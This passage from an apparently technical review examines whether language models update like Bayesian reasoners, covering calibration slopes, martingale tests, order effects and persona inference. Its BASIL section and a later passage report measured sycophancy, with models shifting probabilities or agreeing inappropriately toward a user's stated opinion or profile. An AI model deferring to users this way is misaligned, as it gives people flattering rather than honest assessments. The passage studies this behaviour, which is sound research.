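| Llama 3 | 1.24 | 73.8% | 0.658 | 0.381 |
| Llama 3 | 8.03 | 74.7% | 0.739 | 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 | 74.3% | 0.667 | 0.390 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 | 75.8% | 0.743 | 0.482 |

The coefficient rises with model size: across all the models tested, its correlation with the logarithm of the number of parameters is 0.906. It also rises with scores on four of six standard capability benchmarks. The trends for the other two benchmarks and for the amount of training are positive but not statistically significant. But even the best model in the table shifts its beliefs in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time, and every model shifts them too little on average.

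Most of the test's items concern what a speaker prefers rather than who the speaker is, and people of very different kinds like Jane Austen. A model can also do well without any notion of a speaker, because Jane Austen and social observation tend to occur together in all sorts of writing, much as clinical terms recur within a document. The prior times the likelihood is the probability of the two completions with the author's name first, and the posterior times the probability of the evidence is their probability with the author's name last. So the expected and observed updates match exactly when changing the order leaves the relative probabilities of the candidate authors the same. A model could meet that condition by tracking which phrases occur together.

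### A high correlation with the wrong slope

Correlation measures whether larger expected updates go with larger observed ones, but not whether the observed updates are the right size. In the physician example, a reader who always moves half as far in log odds as Bayes' rule requires would add 0.90 instead of 1.79 for each message with the term, and subtract 0.41 instead of 0.81 for each message without it. This reader's updates would have a correlation of exactly 1 with the correct ones, but a slope of 0.5, which is slightly better than the best in the table.

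| Messages so far, all with the term | Correct posterior for physician | Posterior after half-sized updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The second reader needs two messages to become as confident as the first is after one. This is a substantial error for a persona account because it affects how quickly a model should settle on a character in a conversation.

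Imran and colleagues chose a correlation over the average squared gap between expected and observed updates because the squared gap has a worse flaw. A model that gives every word the same probability gets a perfect score on it, since its expected and observed updates are all zero. They suggest this may be why an earlier study, which used an error measure, found no improvement in Bayesian consistency between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The correlation avoids this problem but can't detect under-updating, so it has to be read together with the slope.

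The slope may also exaggerate the under-updating. The expected updates come from the model's own word probabilities, which depend on irrelevant details of phrasing as well as on the candidate. Random error in the expected updates flattens the fitted line because they are on the horizontal axis. As a rough correction, if all the scatter came from the expected updates and the underlying relationship were a straight line, the true slope would be the reported slope divided by the square of the correlation coefficient. For the largest Qwen model that is 0.482 / 0.743², or 0.87. The same calculation gives between 0.74 and 0.93 for seven of the other models, and more than 1 for the smallest GPT-2 and Pythia models.

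The true values probably lie between the reported and the corrected ones, because the observed updates must contain some error too. So under-updating seems real for most of these models, but it may be much milder than a slope below one half suggests. Imran and colleagues also found that the slope is lower when the evidence is less probable, and they leave the cause open. Measurement error would produce the same pattern, because their evidence ranges from a few words to several clauses, and longer passages are less probable and give irrelevant wording more chances to affect the likelihoods.

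### Larger models and known likelihoods

The models above are all base models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) computes the same coefficient for post-trained models of 20 to 70 billion parameters playing games against opponents with hidden characteristics. In the simplest game, the opponent is one of two types, each choosing between two actions at its own fixed rates. The correct update after each action follows from those rates, so the expected update has no measurement error.

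The researchers measured beliefs by asking the model and by training a simple classifier to read the opponent's type from the model's internal activations. Early in the games, the beliefs read from activations followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the stated ones. For Llama 3.1 70B, the slope for the beliefs read from activations was close to 1 in the first rounds and fell below 1 later. The coefficient also fell, to less than half its starting value by round 10. In The Chameleon, a party game in which players give one-word clues and try to spot the one who doesn't know the secret word, the coefficient fell that far by the third turn.

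These hidden types are closer to a persona than a favourite author is, because the model has to infer what sort of player is producing the behaviour. But the early slope of 1 could come partly from the classifier rather than the model. The experimenters trained the classifier on the true answers, which tends to make a classifier's probabilities match the actual frequencies.

Models do much better when they can reason in writing before answering. Filbry and colleagues invented families of proteins, gave models the exact prior and likelihoods along with experimental results, and asked for the posterior. Without written reasoning, the newer models often picked the right protein but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning, their answers were almost exactly right on the simpler version of the task. In games of twenty questions about animals, where the likelihoods came from the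 model's own judgments, reasoning kept Gemma 4 31B mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

So recent models can apply Bayes' rule as a calculation when a problem calls for it. The persona account requires them to weight characters correctly while predicting the next word of an ordinary conversation, and a model that can do the calculation may still fail at this.

### When the evidence is the user's own opinion

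Suppose a user tells an assistant "I believe this negotiation will succeed", and the assistant raises its estimate of the chance of success. This could be sycophancy, meaning that the assistant defers to the opinion because it is the user's, or it could be a sensible response to someone who knows the situation. Atwell and colleagues designed BASIL (Bayesian Assessment of Sycophancy in LLMs) to tell the two apart.

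They asked models to forecast how a conversation will end, judge whether an action is moral, and judge whether a behaviour is acceptable in a given country. For each item, they asked for the probability of an outcome, the probability of some evidence if the outcome holds and if it doesn't, and the probability of the outcome given the evidence. They then repeated the last question with an added opinion, attributed either to a person with a common first name or to the user. The change in the model's answer when the named person's opinion is added measures the effect of hearing anyone's view. The further change when the opinion is attributed to the user instead is their measure of sycophancy.

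The average shifts in log odds, for models that answered with a single percentage, were:

| Model | No opinion to user's opinion | No opinion to named person's | Named person's to user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.161 | −0.042 | 1.163 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.551 | −0.079 | 0.624 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.641 | 0.264 | 0.351 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.294 | 0.183 | 0.201 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.398 | 0.323 | 0.075 |
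| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.152 | 0.083 | 0.069 |

All six shifts in the last column are statistically significant. They would raise a probability of 50% to 76% for Llama 3.2 1B and to 52% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The control reverses the sycophancy ranking of GPT-4o mini and Phi-4. GPT-4o mini's answers shift more than Phi-4's when the user's opinion is added, but most of that shift also occurs when the opinion belongs to a stranger. The part specific to the user is less than half of Phi-4's. The same reversal appears when the models answer each question five times.

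The control is imperfect because a user who describes a negotiation may have taken part in it, in which case their opinion deserves more weight than that of an unknown Emma or James. Atwell and colleagues don't ask the models how likely each person would be to hold the opinion if it were true and if it were false, so they can't say how much more weight it deserves. Some of what they count as sycophancy could be a reasonable inference about who knows more.

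A similar problem affects their second measure, the change in a model's distance from the Bayesian posterior. They calculate that posterior from the original evidence without the user's opinion, so any use of the opinion, however sensible, counts as a departure from the target. They report that the opinion increases the error when a model's estimate was already too high and usually reduces it when the estimate was too low. This is largely arithmetic, since raising an estimate that is already too high moves it further from the target.

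The models were already inconsistent before the user expressed an opinion. The typical gap between the stated and the implied posterior ranged from 20 percentage points for GPT-4o mini to 45 for Mistral 7B, and adding the user's opinion changed the gap by at most 6 points in either direction. Some of the gap may come from the materials. Another model wrote the evidence for two of the tasks, and human annotators rated only 77% of a sample from one and 92% of a sample from the other as high quality.

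BASIL's hypotheses concern outcomes and moral judgments, not speakers, but its results matter for any attempt to measure a persona by asking about it. On the persona account, the assistant's stated probability is something a character says, and an agreeable character would give a hopeful user a higher number. The network could update correctly on who the user is and what such a user wants to hear, and still produce a number that breaks Bayes' rule when treated as a belief about the negotiation.

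## Do models pass the statistical tests of Bayesian consistency?

Any measure of what a model infers about a speaker depends on how the experimenter words a label or a question. Testing the martingale property avoids this problem because the experimenter can use the model's predictions without naming a persona. If a model is inferring something fixed about the source of its data, text it generates itself should not, on average, change its forecasts.

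### The founding test

Falck and colleagues ran the original test in 2024 on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all long since superseded. They used three kinds of artificial data: coin flips written as ones and zeros, numbers scattered around an unknown mean, and patient records in which 70% of people with a fever and 30% of those without one had a certain disease. Each prompt said that the data were independent draws from one source, so their order should not have affected a model's predictions.

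For the coins and the numbers, each model was given 20, 50 or 100 observations and then generated 200 continuations. Falck and colleagues calculated three statistics from these continuations and compared them with those of a reference Bayesian model. For the coins, the reference model started with every bias equally likely. A language model failed if its value lay outside the range that covered 95% of the reference model's values.

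Write $n$ for the number of observations, $m$ for the length of a continuation, $J$ for the number of continuations and $z^{(j)}_{n+i}$ for the $i$-th item of the $j$-th one. The first statistic compares the two halves of the continuations:

$$T_1 = \frac{2}{Jm}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2}\left(g(z^{(j)}_{n+i}) - g(z^{(j)}_{n+i+m/2})\right)$$

For coin flips, $g(z)=z$, and $T_1$ is the share of ones in the first half minus the share in the second. The test on scattered numbers also uses $g(z)=z^2$, which detects a change in spread. If the model is Bayesian, $T_1$ should be zero in both cases, apart from sampling noise.

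The second statistic looks at pairs of items:

$$T_{2,k} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\Big(z^{(j)}_{n+i}\,z^{(j)}_{n+i+1} - z^{(j)}_{n+i}\,z^{(j)}_{n+i+k}\Big)$$

Here $i$ runs from 1 to $m-k-1$. For coin flips, this is how often two consecutive flips are both ones, minus how often two flips $k$ places apart are both ones. If a single coin produced all the flips, each flip is equally informative about every later one, so the difference is zero. $T_2$ can catch problems that $T_1$ misses. In the earlier example of the shared account, where a new writer may take over before each message, the clinical term appears in 20% of messages at every position, so $T_1$ is zero. But the term appears in both the first and second messages with probability 0.0700, and in both the first and third with probability 0.0625, so $T_2$ is not zero.

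The third statistic measures uncertainty. From each continuation, the experimenter estimates the coin's bias $\hat\theta$, and then takes the width of the middle half of the estimates:

$$T_3 = Q_{0.75}\big(\hat\theta^{(1)},\dots,\hat\theta^{(J)}\big) - Q_{0.25}\big(\hat\theta^{(1)},\dots,\hat\theta^{(J)}\big)$$

If the continuations grow in proportion to the data, four times as many observed flips should halve this width.

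On coin flips, most models passed the first two checks when the continuation was half as long as the data, with GPT-4 the main exception. Models failed more often when it was twice as long. When the openly available models continued 100 flips for another 1,000, they wrote ones steadily more often.

The models did worse on the scattered numbers. With a true mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, though the models often passed on short continuations when the mean was 0. GPT-3.5's continuations instead varied too little. The prompt gave the variance as 1, and a Bayesian reader's continuations must have a variance above 1 because the reader is also unsure of the mean, but GPT-3.5's had a variance of 0.71. On the patient records, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models for which Falck and colleagues report results, both deviated from the reference.

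Uncertainty about the coin shrank too slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. An unusual prior can't easily explain GPT-3.5's results, because GPT-3.5 was too confident after a few flips but too uncertain after many. The early overconfidence would require a strong prior close to the coin's true bias, and such a prior would also have kept uncertainty low after many flips.

Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They have falsified it for exact Bayesian inference, but their test is strict. The margin they plot for harmless errors is 0.1/*n*, or 0.002 after 50 flips, and a persona account could still hold if the errors were many times larger. We therefore need to know how large the inconsistencies are, as well as whether the predictions fail the test.

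### Does older evidence fade?

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reached a more favourable conclusion with somewhat newer small models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2. Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. The base models mostly kept giving heads a probability of 60 to 80% even when told how biased the coin was. Seeing three actual flips improved the forecasts a lot, but even 100 did not bring them all the way to the true bias. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the error to bad priors rather than bad updating.

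They then gave models 100 flips, the first 50 from a coin that lands heads 75% of the time and the rest from one that lands heads 25% of the time. Ordinary Bayesian counting matched the general shape of the forecasts, but a version that discounts old flips fitted better. This version keeps a running score for heads, $\alpha$, and for tails, $\beta$. At each flip it multiplies both by a number $\gamma$ slightly below one, then adds one to the score for the side that came up. Its forecast of heads is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. If $\gamma$ is 0.95, a flip 14 places back counts about half as much as the latest one.

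The coin changed halfway through, and a Bayesian reader who allows for changes should discount old flips, so the models' discounting isn't necessarily a fault. Showing that models discount old flips when they shouldn't would require fitting the discount to flips from a single coin, in a prompt that rules out a change.

Discounting also cannot account for the drift that Falck and colleagues found. Write $p$ for the forecast and $S$ for $\alpha+\beta$, so that $\alpha = pS$. The average forecast after one more self-generated flip is

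$$p\cdot\frac{\gamma pS+1}{\gamma S+1} + (1-p)\cdot\frac{\gamma pS}{\gamma S+1} = p$$

So a discounting forecaster, like the smoothing forecaster, has the martingale property and would pass the first two checks. It would fail the third, because its total score can never settle above $1/(1-\gamma)$ (20 flips' worth when $\gamma$ is 0.95), so its uncertainty would stop shrinking. Discounting may therefore partly explain why uncertainty shrank too slowly in Llama-2-7B, but something else must have caused the drift towards ones.

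### What inconsistency costs

To measure how much inconsistency harms prediction, Chlon and colleagues score a forecaster by its log loss $L_n$, the sum over $n$ items of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually came next. If a Bayesian forecaster $B$ describes the data correctly, a model $Q$ has an expected extra loss of

$$\mathbb{E}_B\big[L_n(Q)-L_n(B)\big] = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_B\big[\mathrm{KL}(b_t\,\|\,q_t)\big]$$

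where $b_t$ and $q_t$ are their forecasts of item $t$, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the expected extra loss from using $q_t$ when $b_t$ is right.

A small loss is weak evidence by itself, because after many examples every sensible method makes nearly the same forecast. So Chlon and colleagues also compared the models with a forecaster that repeats the observed frequencies, and with one that first adds one to every count. The table gives the distance, in bits, between each of these forecasters and Qwen2.5-7B (released in 2024), after averaging Qwen's forecasts over different orders of the same examples. All forecasts include a 1% share of uniform guessing to avoid zero probabilities.

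| Data | Examples | Distance from Bayesian forecast | From raw frequencies | From add-one frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two symbols | 4 | 0.011 | 0.145 | 0.028 |
| Two symbols | 16 | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| Two symbols | 256 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Four symbols | 4 | 0.116 | 0.878 | 0.128 |
| Four symbols | 16 | 0.050 | 0.134 | 0.054 |
| Four symbols | 256 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

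Qwen does more than copy frequencies, since it gives some probability to symbols it hasn't seen. But the Bayesian forecast here adds one half to every count, and the add-one forecast is also Bayesian, with a slightly different prior. So the results fit a network that counts symbols and adds a small constant. That procedure is Bayesian for this task, and it doesn't require representing who or what produced the symbols. Matching average predictions also wouldn't identify the network's posterior, since Aswadi and colleagues show that two differently shaped posteriors can have the same average.

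The gap between Qwen2.5-7B and the Bayesian forecast was also much larger on a harder task, where the model read pairs of digits related by a noisy straight line and predicted the missing digit in the last pair. Its forecast was 0.77 bits from the Bayesian one with four pairs and still 0.13 bits away with 100. With four pairs, the forecast was nearer to the Bayesian one than to a standard line of best fit in 95% of cases, but this doesn't show that it was close to either.

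### What "in expectation" averages over

The title of the paper by Chlon and colleagues calls language models Bayesian "in expectation", and two averages are involved. The first is over the sequences of data that might have occurred. The second is over all the orders in which the same evidence could have appeared, where order carries no information. For a given body of evidence, with $q^g$ for the forecast after order $g$ and $\bar q$ for the average over orders,

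$$\mathbb{E}_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q^g) = \mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q) + J_{\text{order}}$$

The last term measures how much worse the model does, on average, when it reads the evidence in one order instead of averaging over all orders, and it is never negative.

Suppose the correct forecast for the clinical term is 0.30, and a model gives 0.36 after one order of the messages and 0.24 after the other. The average is right, so the whole loss comes from the order term, and it is only about 0.013 bits per forecast. But with the rates in the physician example, these forecasts imply a 52% and a 28% chance, respectively, that the writer is a physician, while the correct figure is 40%.

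Each user's conversation has only one order, so the average doesn't show that the model is Bayesian within it. The average supports a weaker claim, that order effects reduce predictive accuracy only slightly on simple data. Chlon and colleagues prove that a small average loss limits how far forecasts can differ between orders, but the limit is loose. With 256 coin flips in a single order, Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.020 bits per forecast. By their inequality, a loss of that size still allows the probabilities from two random orders to typically differ by up to 17 percentage points.

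Order can also affect the loss more with real text. When Qwen2.5-7B answered questions from 3 to 60 passages of evidence, averaging over orders of the passages reduced its loss by 0.104 nats (0.15 bits) per token. For Llama 3.1 8B, the reduction was about a tenth as large. On multiple-choice exam questions with eight worked examples, the reduction for Qwen was 0.0023 nats.

Chlon and colleagues trace much of the order sensitivity to positional encoding, the signal that gives a transformer each token's position in the text. Without changing Qwen's weights, they restarted the position numbers at the beginning of every example, so the numbers no longer showed which example came first. On a prediction task where order was irrelevant, the variation between orders fell about 21-fold, while the loss rose only from 0.616 to 0.636. On another task, where the first example had a special meaning, the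 same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66.

They also trained small networks from scratch with and without positional encoding, and only those without it were unaffected by input order. This is weaker evidence than the Qwen experiment, because the way these networks pooled their inputs guaranteed that result once the encoding was removed. The Qwen experiment also shows why developers can't simply remove positional information, since a model can't follow a conversation without information about which message came first.

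### Ordinary questions and written reasoning

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test to multiple-choice questions, which are closer than coin flips to what people usually ask. Using Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, they asked a model to answer the same question repeatedly in one context and read the exact probability of each option before every answer. On a commonsense question, Llama's average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Putting five of the model's ordinary answers into the prompt beforehand removed most of the drift.

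Networks trained specifically to make Bayesian predictions show a similar drift. *Position* (2025) reports that their forecasts narrow slightly over the first few self-generated items and then hold steady, so a little early drift doesn't prove that a model has learned an entirely different procedure.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent belief all along but cannot reach it immediately. Their accuracy figures make this hard to accept. On the commonsense benchmark, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% of the time when they took its settled answer from a long series without the five starting answers. The prompt asked for a series of answers and gave a mixed string of letters as an example, which may have pushed the model away from its normal answers. Kim and colleagues also point out that a steady average is necessary but not sufficient for the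 martingale property.

He et al. applied their looser test, which compares the confidence a model expresses before and after written reasoning, to six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. They count a positive score as belief entrenchment, and found one in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting questions, 0.086 for guessing whether a conference had accepted a paper, and 0.103 for contested opinions from an online forum. With a score of 0.1, two beliefs that start at 0.3 and 0.7 move 0.04 further apart at each step of reasoning. When a model debated a copy of itself about forecasts, some scores were positive and others negative, and none was statistically significant.

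A positive score can have causes other than stubbornness. If a model's initial estimates are too cautious, good reasoning should move them towards the extremes, which produces a positive score even though the forecasts are improving. He and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation, because the combinations with larger scores on forecasting questions also made less accurate predictions. Models may also simply write more decisively at the end of an argument than at the beginning, which is harder to rule out. The model that judged confidence agreed fairly well with two human raters, but all three were rating the tone of the prose. On the persona account, a model could also plausibly infer a character who becomes more committed to a position while arguing for it.

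### A martingale test for personas

No published study seems to have applied a martingale test to persona inference. The method of Kim and colleagues could be adapted to do this, roughly as follows.

1. Choose an opening of several messages that leaves the model unsure who wrote them. They should come from a format with a single author, such as a diary, so that a change of speaker cannot explain a drift.
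2. Add a fixed question about the writer's identity, record the probability of each answer, and delete the question so that it cannot influence what follows.
3. Let the model write that person's next messages several hundred times from the same opening, sampling from its unaltered probabilities.
4. Ask the same question after each continuation, and compare the average answer with the first one.

After seeing one message with the clinical term, the Bayesian reader assigns a probability of 0.60 to a physician. The next message has a 0.4 probability of containing the term, which would raise the reader's answer to 0.90, and a 0.6 probability of lacking it, which would lower the answer to 0.40. The weighted average of these two answers is again 0.60. Next-word prediction doesn't guarantee this result for a language model, because the question asked after a continuation is part of a different text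 from the question asked before it.

Suppose a model writes the messages exactly as this reader would predict them, but its answers move only half as far in log odds as they should. After the first message it puts the probability of a physician at 0.38. One message later its average answer is 0.41, and after many messages it approaches 0.60, because 60% of the continuations turn out to be by physicians. With 400 continuations, the sampling error after one message would be about 0.008, so the small initial rise would be detectable. But longer continuations make the inconsistency far more obvious, so the experimenter should ask the question at several lengths. The results of Falck and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues also suggest testing several lengths, since one group found drift mainly in long continuations and the other mainly in the first few answers.

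A model that gave the same answer whatever it read would pass the test, so the experimenter also needs to confirm that real evidence changes the answers. Running the test from many openings, with first answers spread between 0 and 1, would show whether beliefs tend to move towards the extremes or back towards some default character. Some openings should also state who is writing. For these, the answer should start near 1 and stay there. If it falls, the cause is probably the length of the text or the model slipping out of character, rather than how it weighs evidence.

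Tests of post-trained models need another precaution. Chat interfaces label the user's text and the model's own, and a model that can distinguish the two may reasonably treat them differently. Falck and colleagues had this problem with GPT-4 and solved it by generating one item at a time and moving each into the user's part of the prompt. Experimenters could do the same with an unknown writer's messages.

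The experimenter should also calculate $T_1$ for the clinical term in the same continuations. In the example with half-sized updates, the term appears in 40% of messages at every position, so $T_1$ is zero while the answers climb from 0.38 to 0.60. That combination would mean the model's answers about the writer were inconsistent even though its writing was consistent. If $T_1$ also differed from zero, the writing would be drifting too, and rewording the question would not fix it.

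## Does the order of the evidence matter?

A Bayesian reader of independent messages from one fixed writer reaches the same conclusion in any order, so an experimenter can test a model by giving it the same evidence in two orders and comparing its answers. To describe how the answers might differ, let each position *i* have a weight $w_i$:

$$\log \frac{P(z_1 \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(z_2 \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)} = \log \frac{P(z_1)}{P(z_2)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \log \frac{P(x_i \mid z_1)}{P(x_i \mid z_2)}$$

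The Bayesian reader gives every position a weight of 1. Under primacy, early positions have larger weights than late ones, and under recency the reverse is true. Under neglect of the middle, both ends have larger weights than the positions between them.

Suppose six messages arrive from the possible physician, three with the clinical term and three without it.

| Reader | Weights | Posterior for physician, term in first three messages | Term in last three messages |
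|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Primacy | 1, 1, 1, ½, ½, ½ | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Recency | ½, ½, ½, 1, 1, 1 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Neglect of the middle | 1, ½, ½, ½, ½, 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The last reader gives the same wrong answer both times, so the most common design, swapping the two halves of the evidence, can't detect neglect of the middle. To detect it, the experimenter has to move one piece of evidence through several positions.

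### Shuffled facts and traits

The first careful experiment on persona order is now dated, because it used networks far smaller than today's. In *Towards Robust Personalized Dialogue Generation via Order-Insensitive Representation Regularization*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 and BART, with under 140 million parameters each, on conversations in which a five-sentence profile describes the speaker. They tried every order of the profile's sentences and scored each reply by its word overlap with what a person had written. GPT-2 scored 16.8 with the best order for each conversation and 11.9 with the worst. BART scored 28.2 with the best and 4.7 with the worst.

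These extremes exaggerate the effect. Five sentences have 120 possible orders, and the models sampled their replies at random, so the best of 120 replies would probably score much higher than the worst even if order had little influence. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the profiles at random 100 times, GPT-2's average score over the whole test set had a standard deviation of only about 0.04. They also tested the effect more directly by holding the reply fixed. For one short reply from BART, the KL divergence between the network's outputs after two orders of the profile ranged from 0.11 to 0.31 per word. It would be zero if order had no effect. The order of facts such as a person's job and pets carries almost no information, so this is a real inconsistency, though they print only one example.

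Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, adapted a 1946 experiment in which Solomon Asch found that people's impressions of a person depend most on the traits they hear first. Hämäläinen wrote 200 pairs of job candidates. Both candidates in a pair had the same six traits, but one list began with the three good traits and the other with the three bad ones. He asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since superseded, to choose between the candidates in each pair and, separately, to rate each candidate from 1 to 5.

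| Model | Chose good-first candidate | Chose bad-first | Rated good-first higher | Rated bad-first higher | Equal ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.5% | 31% | 9.5% | 23% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47.5% | 47.5% | 1.5% | 59% | 39.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 5% | 17.5% | 77.5% |

Claude refused every choice, saying the candidates were identical. GPT-4o showed primacy when it had to choose. When it rated the candidates separately, it leaned towards recency, as did the other two models. No single way of weighting earlier and later evidence can produce both of GPT-4o's results.

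Order might carry a little information here, because people who describe someone often begin with what matters most. That could justify giving earlier traits somewhat more weight, but not Gemini's higher ratings for candidates whose good traits came last. The many equal ratings are weak evidence of consistency, since small shifts don't show on a five-point scale and the design can't show whether models neglect traits in the middle.

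### Two personas in one prompt

In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two opposing personas with equal authority, such as a buyer and a seller. They put both descriptions in one system prompt (the developer's instructions at the top of the context) and tested each order. Another model scored each reply from −2 (fully in line with one persona) to +2 (fully in line with the other).

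Overall, order seemed to matter little. Among replies that leaned either way, 52.5% favoured the persona named first, and swapping the order moved the average score by 0.105. But larger effects in opposite directions partly cancelled out in that average. The next table gives the change in score towards the persona named first, calculated from Lee and colleagues' averages for each pair.

| Pair | Shift towards the persona named first |
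|---|---|
| Buyer, seller | +0.83 |
| Risk-seeking, risk-averse | +0.64 |
| Introvert, extravert | +0.24 |
| Affirming, challenging | +0.06 |
| Quantitative, plain-speaking | −0.06 |
| Helpful, cautious | −0.25 |
| Deontologist, utilitarian | −0.30 |
| Conservative, progressive | −0.32 |

Each average covers up to 900 replies, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger shifts. When a model was given only one persona of a pair, switching to the other moved the score by 2.58 to 3.76. Position therefore had up to about a third of the effect of switching personas.

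In four of the eight pairs, the second persona gained. A uniform positional bias can't explain this, because it would favour the same position in every pair. Nor can the convention that a writer who describes someone as "a buyer and a seller" may mean the first role to be the main one, which would always favour the first persona. The effect also depended on the wording. It was 0.298 when the prompt said "You are both", and no more than 0.042 with two other phrasings that gave the personas equal standing.

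### Early and late clues to who is speaking

A closer test of persona inference would move one clue about the speaker's identity from early to late in a conversation and change nothing else. Researchers usually control for order instead of studying it. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) gives models 31 attributes of real survey respondents, always in the same order with personal values last, and names this as a limitation. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) randomises the order of identity cues across conversations, which stops positional effects from distorting the averages but doesn't measure them. *Understanding the Role of User Profile* (2024) found that items from a user's history affected personalisation more when they were nearer the start of the context.

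More recent evidence suggests that an early profile loses influence as a conversation grows. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a profile of the user raised the rate at which models agreed inappropriately by 7.0 percentage points in a new conversation. After 32,000 tokens, the increase was 3.9 points if the conversation was analytical and 1.8 points if it was in keeping with the profile.

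The larger fall is roughly what Bayes' rule would predict, because a long conversation with the same kind of person already contains most of the information in the profile. Analytical conversation should reveal much less about the user, so the fall from 7.0 to 3.9 points looks more like the model giving less weight to old evidence. But such a conversation might also show that the user wants analysis more than agreement, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

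*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tests the effect of position more cleanly, though not with personas. It places the same piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth among neutral items and asks for the model's belief each time. The neutral items stay in the same order, so position carries no information. In four of the models, including both modes of Qwen3, the evidence moved the belief further when it came first. Written reasoning reduced this bias in Qwen3 by 0.49 decibans (a unit of log odds), or a factor of about 1.12 in the odds. An experimenter could apply the same design to personas, with nine messages that any writer might send and one that only a physician would be likely to send.

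*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports a violation in the other direction. In a mock trial, the probability of conviction dropped sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, even if the prompt told the models to apply Bayes' rule. If the weak evidence still favoured guilt, it should have raised the probability slightly. But a prosecutor chooses the order of the evidence and may turn to a weak exhibit after running out of strong ones, so the order can be informative.

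Models can learn when order matters and when it doesn't. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained base models to predict the next choice of a participant in a psychology experiment from that person's earlier choices. When they shuffled the earlier trials, the predictions stayed the same in an experiment with independent trials and changed in one where each trial depended on previous responses, as a Bayesian reader's would. This is encouraging for the persona account because the task is to predict one person from their past behaviour. However, Oh and Gobet ran the shuffling test on only two experiments, and they had trained the models on data of this kind, whereas a general assistant has to work out from the conversation whether order matters.

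Corrections need a different test, because reversing the messages may change their meaning. If a user's hobbies suggest one background and the user states another, the explicit statement should usually outweigh the stereotype in either order. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) found that for several demographic groups, the stereotyped inference persisted even when the user explicitly identified with a different group. Unless users often misstate their own background, these models gave the statement too little weight, and the order of the messages would not justify that.

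### Where the three patterns may come from

One proposed cause of primacy is that most language models process text from left to right, so the first item is available while the network processes everything after it. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) tested this by training networks to recall lists. A recurrent network that reads strictly from left to right recalled the beginning almost perfectly. T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, was about equally likely to start its recall from anywhere in the list.

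The same work attributes recency to training. Predicting text often requires information from just a few words back, so training rewards quick access to recent items. Some tasks also require information from anywhere in the context, which in a left-to-right network favours items at the beginning. On this explanation, models neglect the middle only because items there get neither advantage. *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023), a study of recall, likewise found primacy in all the models it tested but recency in only some.

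Recalling evidence is a different task from weighing it, but a clue that the network doesn't retrieve has no effect on the persona. It is therefore plausible that models neglect clues in the middle of long conversations, though none of the persona experiments above shows this.

Favoring recent evidence may also be partly rational, since a reader who allows for a change of speaker should discount old evidence. A network that learned to do this from ordinary text might keep doing it even when the speaker stays the same. *Task Schema and Binding* (2025) reports that the recency effect is stronger in tasks a model knows little about beforehand, with a rank correlation of −0.49 between prior knowledge and recency. Bayes' rule explains only part of this pattern, because a weaker prior makes every example count for more but gives no reason to weight late examples more than early ones.

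Post-training also teaches models to give the system message more authority than the user's messages. *Position is Power* (2025) tested six commercial models by putting the same demographic information about the model's audience in either the system prompt or the user's message. The models' descriptions of demographic groups were generally more biased when the information was in the system prompt, and the difference was greater in larger models. But moving the information changes both its position and its apparent source. A developer's statement about a user may be more or less reliable than the user's own, so a Bayesian reader could reasonably respond differently to the two.

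Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these factors using conflicting instructions about ordinary software tasks, such as how to name a field. They scored nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 openly available models. Among replies that followed one instruction or the other, the share following the one at the top of the system message rather than a later one was 6 to 17% in Qwen 3 models, 12 to 42% in Qwen 3.5 models, and 63% and 76% in OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to rank instructions by source, which probably explains much of the difference, although the families also differ in other ways. A persona in the system prompt may therefore be hard to displace in one family and easy in another, for reasons unrelated to how either would infer a character from evidence.

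### All at once or in pieces

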